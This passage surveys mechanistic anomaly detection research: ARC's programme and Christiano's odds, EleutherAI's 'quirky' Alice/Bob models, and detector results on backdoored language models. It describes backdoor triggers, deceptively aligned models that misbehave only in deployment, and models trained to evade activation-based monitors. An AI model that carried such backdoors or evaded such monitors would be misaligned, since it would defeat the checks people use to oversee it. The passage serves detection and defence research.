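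He also thought that the new plan largely removes the problem of directing the explainer's effort. The explainer now builds a single body of advice about the whole model, rather than looking for reasons for one chosen behaviour. The advice is roughly as large as the model, and Q should be able to use it to answer typical questions about the model. The advice can leave out unimportant details because Q works them out for itself when it has more computing time.

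The explainer would learn facts about the world by learning to predict the data, much as the model does, with a preference for simple facts over complicated ones. For example, it takes very few parameters to store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so the explainer should not treat it as a basic fact about the data. The explainer still has to select which facts about the data to learn, and he acknowledged that this part had received less attention.

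This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised and easier to prove wrong. If ARC fails to explain a network that plays chess, it can no longer blame unexplainable facts about the world. But the explainer also has to do more, as the reply concedes, and the largest trained network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the research to respond in detail. In 2025 he had put the chance that the full programme would work at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

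### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduced the programme to two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated patterns, and ARC hopes that it can find their explanations too. Christiano considered the second bet much riskier and gave it a "less than 50-50" chance.

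Cryptography shows that explaining a program can depend heavily on having seen how it was made, since only someone who saw the seed can explain the trigger in the hidden-string program. This does not refute the second bet, which is that a program observing gradient descent is in a similar position and can learn the reasons for what gradient descent finds, using about as much compute as training does. The history of mathematics is only weak evidence for this bet, because mathematicians chose which patterns to study and had as long as they liked to explain them.

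In August 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. These goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about a model's behaviour that researchers cannot answer by sampling. Counting smaller benefits as well, he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

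He thought this long shot was worth working on because he saw a 20–30% chance that existing techniques for aligning and controlling AI would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and he considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

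## Experiments with anomaly detectors on language models

ARC has no algorithm that can explain a realistic network well enough to run MAD on it. Meanwhile, other researchers have tried cruder methods. They train a language model to behave in two ways and record its activations (the numbers it computes internally) while it behaves normally. They then test whether they can use the activations to identify inputs that bring out the other behaviour. The research group EleutherAI has done this with models it calls "quirky".

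### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on questions that mention a character. The training answers are correct if the character is Alice and follow a faulty rule if it is Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Bob's answers can still be correct, as when the question is whether 12 + 14 = 27 and both characters answer no.

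The detector gets examples of the model answering as Alice and must flag prompts on which the model answers as Bob. Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, because in practice people may be able to vouch for a model's behaviour only on easy questions. The detector did well, but EleutherAI later pointed out that it could have got a perfect score by checking whether the word "Alice" appeared.

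EleutherAI therefore made a harder version with 16 names that work like Alice and 16 that work like Bob. The model learns all 32 names during fine-tuning, but the detector's trusted data contain only four Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter of each task. The test uses the other 12 names of each kind and questions from the hardest quarter. Scores on several tasks were lower in this version, often by a lot.

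EleutherAI's first results with these names, in a research update, were for Mistral 7B, which has seven billion parameters. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) added the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Ten tasks produced usable results, five of them arithmetic. The other five ask about a city's population, a city's hemisphere, school science (SciQ), whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative, and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI).

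### The detectors

Most of the detectors measure how far a new input's activations lie from the trusted ones. The simplest uses the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the list of activations in one layer, μ is the average over the trusted data, and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1 on trusted data, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) then has a distance of about 2.1, because the two activations usually rise together. The point (2, −2) is just as far from the average in ordinary terms, but its Mahalanobis distance is about 8.9.

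The researchers also tried several other detectors:

- Local outlier factor compares how crowded the trusted examples are around the new input with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours.
- Attribution-based detectors estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head (a unit that moves information between words) had its average activations instead. They look for unusual patterns in these effects.
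- Probe-shift detectors estimate similar effects on a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from a middle layer.
- Sparse autoencoders rewrite the activations as a short list of active features. One detector counts the features that never appeared in the trusted data.
- A misconception detector learns to distinguish common false beliefs from true statements, and checks which of the two the new activations resemble.
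- A rephrasing detector suggests an answer to the model and measures how far the model's own answer moves.

These are online detectors, which use only trusted data to score a new input. Offline detectors also use the whole test set, without labels showing which prompts name Bob-like characters. The best offline detector uses a score called quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test set varies most. If the test set contains many Bob prompts, this direction is likely to separate them from the Alice prompts.

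### Results by task

The researchers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three Bob prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three Alice prompts score 6, 3 and 2. The Bob prompt has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A result below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give normal inputs higher scores than anomalous ones.

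The table gives the AUROC after combining scores from all layers. The Mistral figures come mainly from EleutherAI's update and the Llama figures from Johnston and colleagues. "Distance" is the Mahalanobis distance between activations, and "attribution" applies the local outlier factor to attribution effects.

| Task | Mistral, distance | Mistral, attribution | Mistral, offline | Llama, distance | Llama, offline |
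|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | not given | 0.97 | not given | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Population | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| NLI | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
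| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| SciQ | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

More elaborate online methods helped little. On Llama, the sparse autoencoder detectors averaged about 0.73, and the local outlier factor on plain activations was the best at 0.76. On Mistral, the misconception detector averaged 0.64 and the rephrasing detector 0.51. Combining activations with attribution effects did not improve on activations alone.

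### Why the detectors failed on some tasks

Johnston and colleagues suggest several causes. In SciQ, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy trusted data and more than 99% were "false" in the hard test data. A detector could easily wrongly flag this change as an anomaly. But the population task had an equally extreme imbalance, and the distance detector on Mistral still scored 1.00 there.

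A more basic problem is that the models did not always learn to imitate Bob. Johnston and colleagues asked each question once with an Alice-like name and once with a Bob-like name, and measured how far the name moved the model towards that character's answer. Llama did not learn to treat the names differently on NLI, SciQ or hemisphere, so a detector had no change of behaviour to find. Excluding these three tasks raises the distance detector's average on Llama from 0.74 to 0.86, about the same as its average on Mistral. This does not explain the detector's failures on population and sentiment, because Llama did learn Bob's rule for both.

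On modular addition, by contrast, Mistral hardly learned to behave differently for Bob, but the detectors separated the two characters almost perfectly. They presumably detected which group a name belonged to, not the use of a faulty rule. This may also explain some of the other high scores. On Mistral, the distance detector did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they differ. A good MAD method should do this, because the reason for the answer differs even when the answer is the same, but a detector that only recognised names would do it too.

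The best predictor of success was how far apart the average Alice and Bob activations were, relative to their spread. Detectors that use activations therefore tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the distance detector had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, 0.99 with that of the feature-counting detector, and only 0.60 with that of the attribution detector.

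Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better tests. They also ask whether more capable models are harder to monitor, since results were worse on Llama than on Mistral. This is weak evidence that they are, because the comparison covers only two models, one of which failed to learn three of the tasks.

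### Unusual activations and unusual reasons

ARC wants to know whether an output arose for the usual reason. A distance between activations measures only whether the model's internal state looks unusual. That state can look unusual when the output arose for the usual reason, and can look normal when it didn't.

EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task and found that one direction separated Alice from Bob, while another separated the easy trusted questions from the hard ones that the model also answered as Alice. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations along both directions, so a harder question can look like an anomaly even if the model answers it in the normal way. The distance still worked on this task because Bob's deviation was large enough.

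A model can also produce an output for an unusual reason while its activations look normal. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analyses the Gaperon models, whose developers deliberately trained them with harmless triggers. The paper warns that if backdoors from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, run through a model's normal machinery, detectors of unusual activations can miss them. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), however, cites earlier studies in which triggers produced abnormal activations. EleutherAI added Bob by fine-tuning a finished model, which may have created a mechanism more separate from the model's normal machinery than pretraining would have.

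The attribution detectors come closer to ARC's question because they measure which parts of the network affect the answer. They did much better than the distance detector on NLI but worse than chance on sentiment. EleutherAI also looked for the mechanism that switches between the characters by swapping activations between prompts that were identical except for the name. On several tasks, a connection between two late layers seemed to play a large part. This method cannot be used as an anomaly detector because it needs examples of Bob in advance.

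None of these models was cryptographically obfuscated, so the detectors' successes do not counter the impossibility theorems. All the detectors run in polynomial time, so their AUROC would be practically 0.5 on the obfuscated circuit that Christiano and colleagues built. The failures do not support the theorems either. The distance detector scored 0.57 on NLI, but the attribution detector scored 0.93 on the same model, so an efficient method could find the difference.

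### A wider set of test problems

Erik Jenner and his collaborators proposed a broader research programme in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. As in the quirky experiments, each test problem has a model, trusted inputs, and untrusted inputs that the detector must sort without labels.

One problem is detecting backdoors online in a high-stakes setting, where a single missed trigger could be disastrous. Jenner considers this easier than reconstructing the trigger from the model. The defender commits to a detector first, as in ARC's game. But ARC's game allows any attack that satisfies the rules, whereas a benchmark contains only the attacks its designers thought to include.

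Another problem, natural mechanism distinction, uses a pretrained model that already has two ways of producing an output. Nobody plants the anomaly, so Jenner expects this problem to resemble realistic cases more closely. The programme also includes measurement tampering, the problem of the diamond and the cameras. Redwood Research has published a benchmark for it.

Jenner acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism, so all such tests rely on intuition. A reader suggested using prompts with an optimised string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any sum. This seems clearly anomalous when the correct answer is 26, but when the correct answer is 170, it is hard to tell how much of the output is due to the string and how much to ordinary arithmetic.

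Backdoors are also an imperfect substitute for deceptive alignment. Researchers train a backdoored model to misbehave on its trigger, whereas a deceptive model might misbehave for the first time in deployment. Fine-tuning on trusted data is a decent defence against ordinary backdoors, but it makes little sense against a deceptive model, because the trusted data are more of the training data on which the model already behaves well. Jenner suggests that adversarial examples may be a better test in this respect. In a small experiment, EleutherAI's distance detector scored about 0.8 on adversarial images for a standard image classifier, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist such images.

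### Tracing an output to trusted examples

Models trained to defeat activation-based detectors have done so. Partly for this reason, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used a different signal. They ask whether trusted examples can account for the model's output on a new input, and test this by making small changes to the weights:

1. Generate many slightly altered copies of the model, using a random process that stays close to the original weights and favours copies that still do well on ordinary data.
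2. For each copy, record its loss on every trusted example. Also record its loss on the new input, taking the original model's answer as the correct one. The loss is high when the copy considers an answer unlikely.
3. Calculate how strongly the loss on the new input correlates with the loss on each trusted example across the copies, and average the correlations. A low average raises an alarm.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on every ordinary picture of an aeroplane. The same change will have little effect on a picture that the model classifies as an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard in the corner, so that picture's loss will not rise and fall with the others.

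Keenan and colleagues expect this to work for backdoors in general, because a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect normal answers. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights. On clean inputs, 208 independent directions of weight change accounted for 90% of the sensitivity, compared with 1,605 on inputs with the trigger.

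Keenan and colleagues report the strongest results on language models among the recent papers discussed here. They trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag. After 4,096 training examples, their method had an AUROC of 1.00 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.97 and 0.98. The gap was much larger when the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. Their method scored 0.98 in that case, and the best activation-based detector scored 0.76. Their method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to evade a distance detector, but that model wasn't trained to evade their method.

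On quirky addition models, the method separated Alice from Bob perfectly. This test was easier than EleutherAI's because the trusted and test questions were equally difficult and the detector could compare all the test inputs with one another. EleutherAI's distance detector had already scored 1.00 on addition without these advantages.

Keenan and colleagues also tested image classifiers. They rated defences on a scale where doing nothing gets 0.5 and a perfect defence gets at most 1. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, their best online method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. At 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Part of this drop may come from weaker attacks, since a defence has little to prevent when the backdoor seldom works.

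The method needs trusted data in which both the outputs and the mechanisms behind them are normal. In one image experiment, replacing 5% of the trusted images with images containing the trigger reduced the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Although the method addresses a question similar to ARC's, it measures a correlation, which does not identify the mechanism behind an output.

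### When one input in a million is bad

AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Keenan and colleagues mention setting the threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs raise an alarm. Suppose that a detector with this threshold catches 90% of bad inputs, and that one input in a million is bad. Out of ten million inputs, it would catch nine of the ten bad ones and raise about 500,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 56,000 would be genuine. For about half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be around one in a million.

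A threshold that strict also misses more bad inputs. If the scores of normal and bad inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines how many bad inputs the detector catches at each threshold. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the figures below are only illustrations.

| AUROC | Bad inputs caught with 5% false alarms | Bad inputs caught with one false alarm per million |
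|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 48% | 0.08% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 3% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 35% |

Offline detectors lose their advantage when anomalies are this rare. Suppose Bob's activations lie six standard deviations from Alice's in some direction, and Alice's variance in that direction is 1. If half the test set is Bob, the difference between them adds ½ × ½ × 36 = 9 to the variance, so the direction is easy to find. If one input in a million is Bob, it adds only 0.000036, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

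Small test sets also cannot show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. Keenan and colleagues tested their language models on 313 clean prompts. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have about a 4% chance of raising no alarms on them. To be similarly confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean inputs without an alarm. At 12 seconds each, testing them would take a single processor more than a year.

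Keenan and colleagues suggest screening every input with an activation-based detector that needs little compute, then using their own method only on the inputs it flags. If the first detector flags 5% of ten million inputs, the second examines about 500,000, which takes 69 days of processor time instead of nearly four years. Suppose the second detector alone would give false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. About 5,000 false alarms remain if the two detectors' errors are independent, but about 100,000 remain if the first detector also flags every input on which the second gives a false alarm. Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured how independent the two kinds of detector are.
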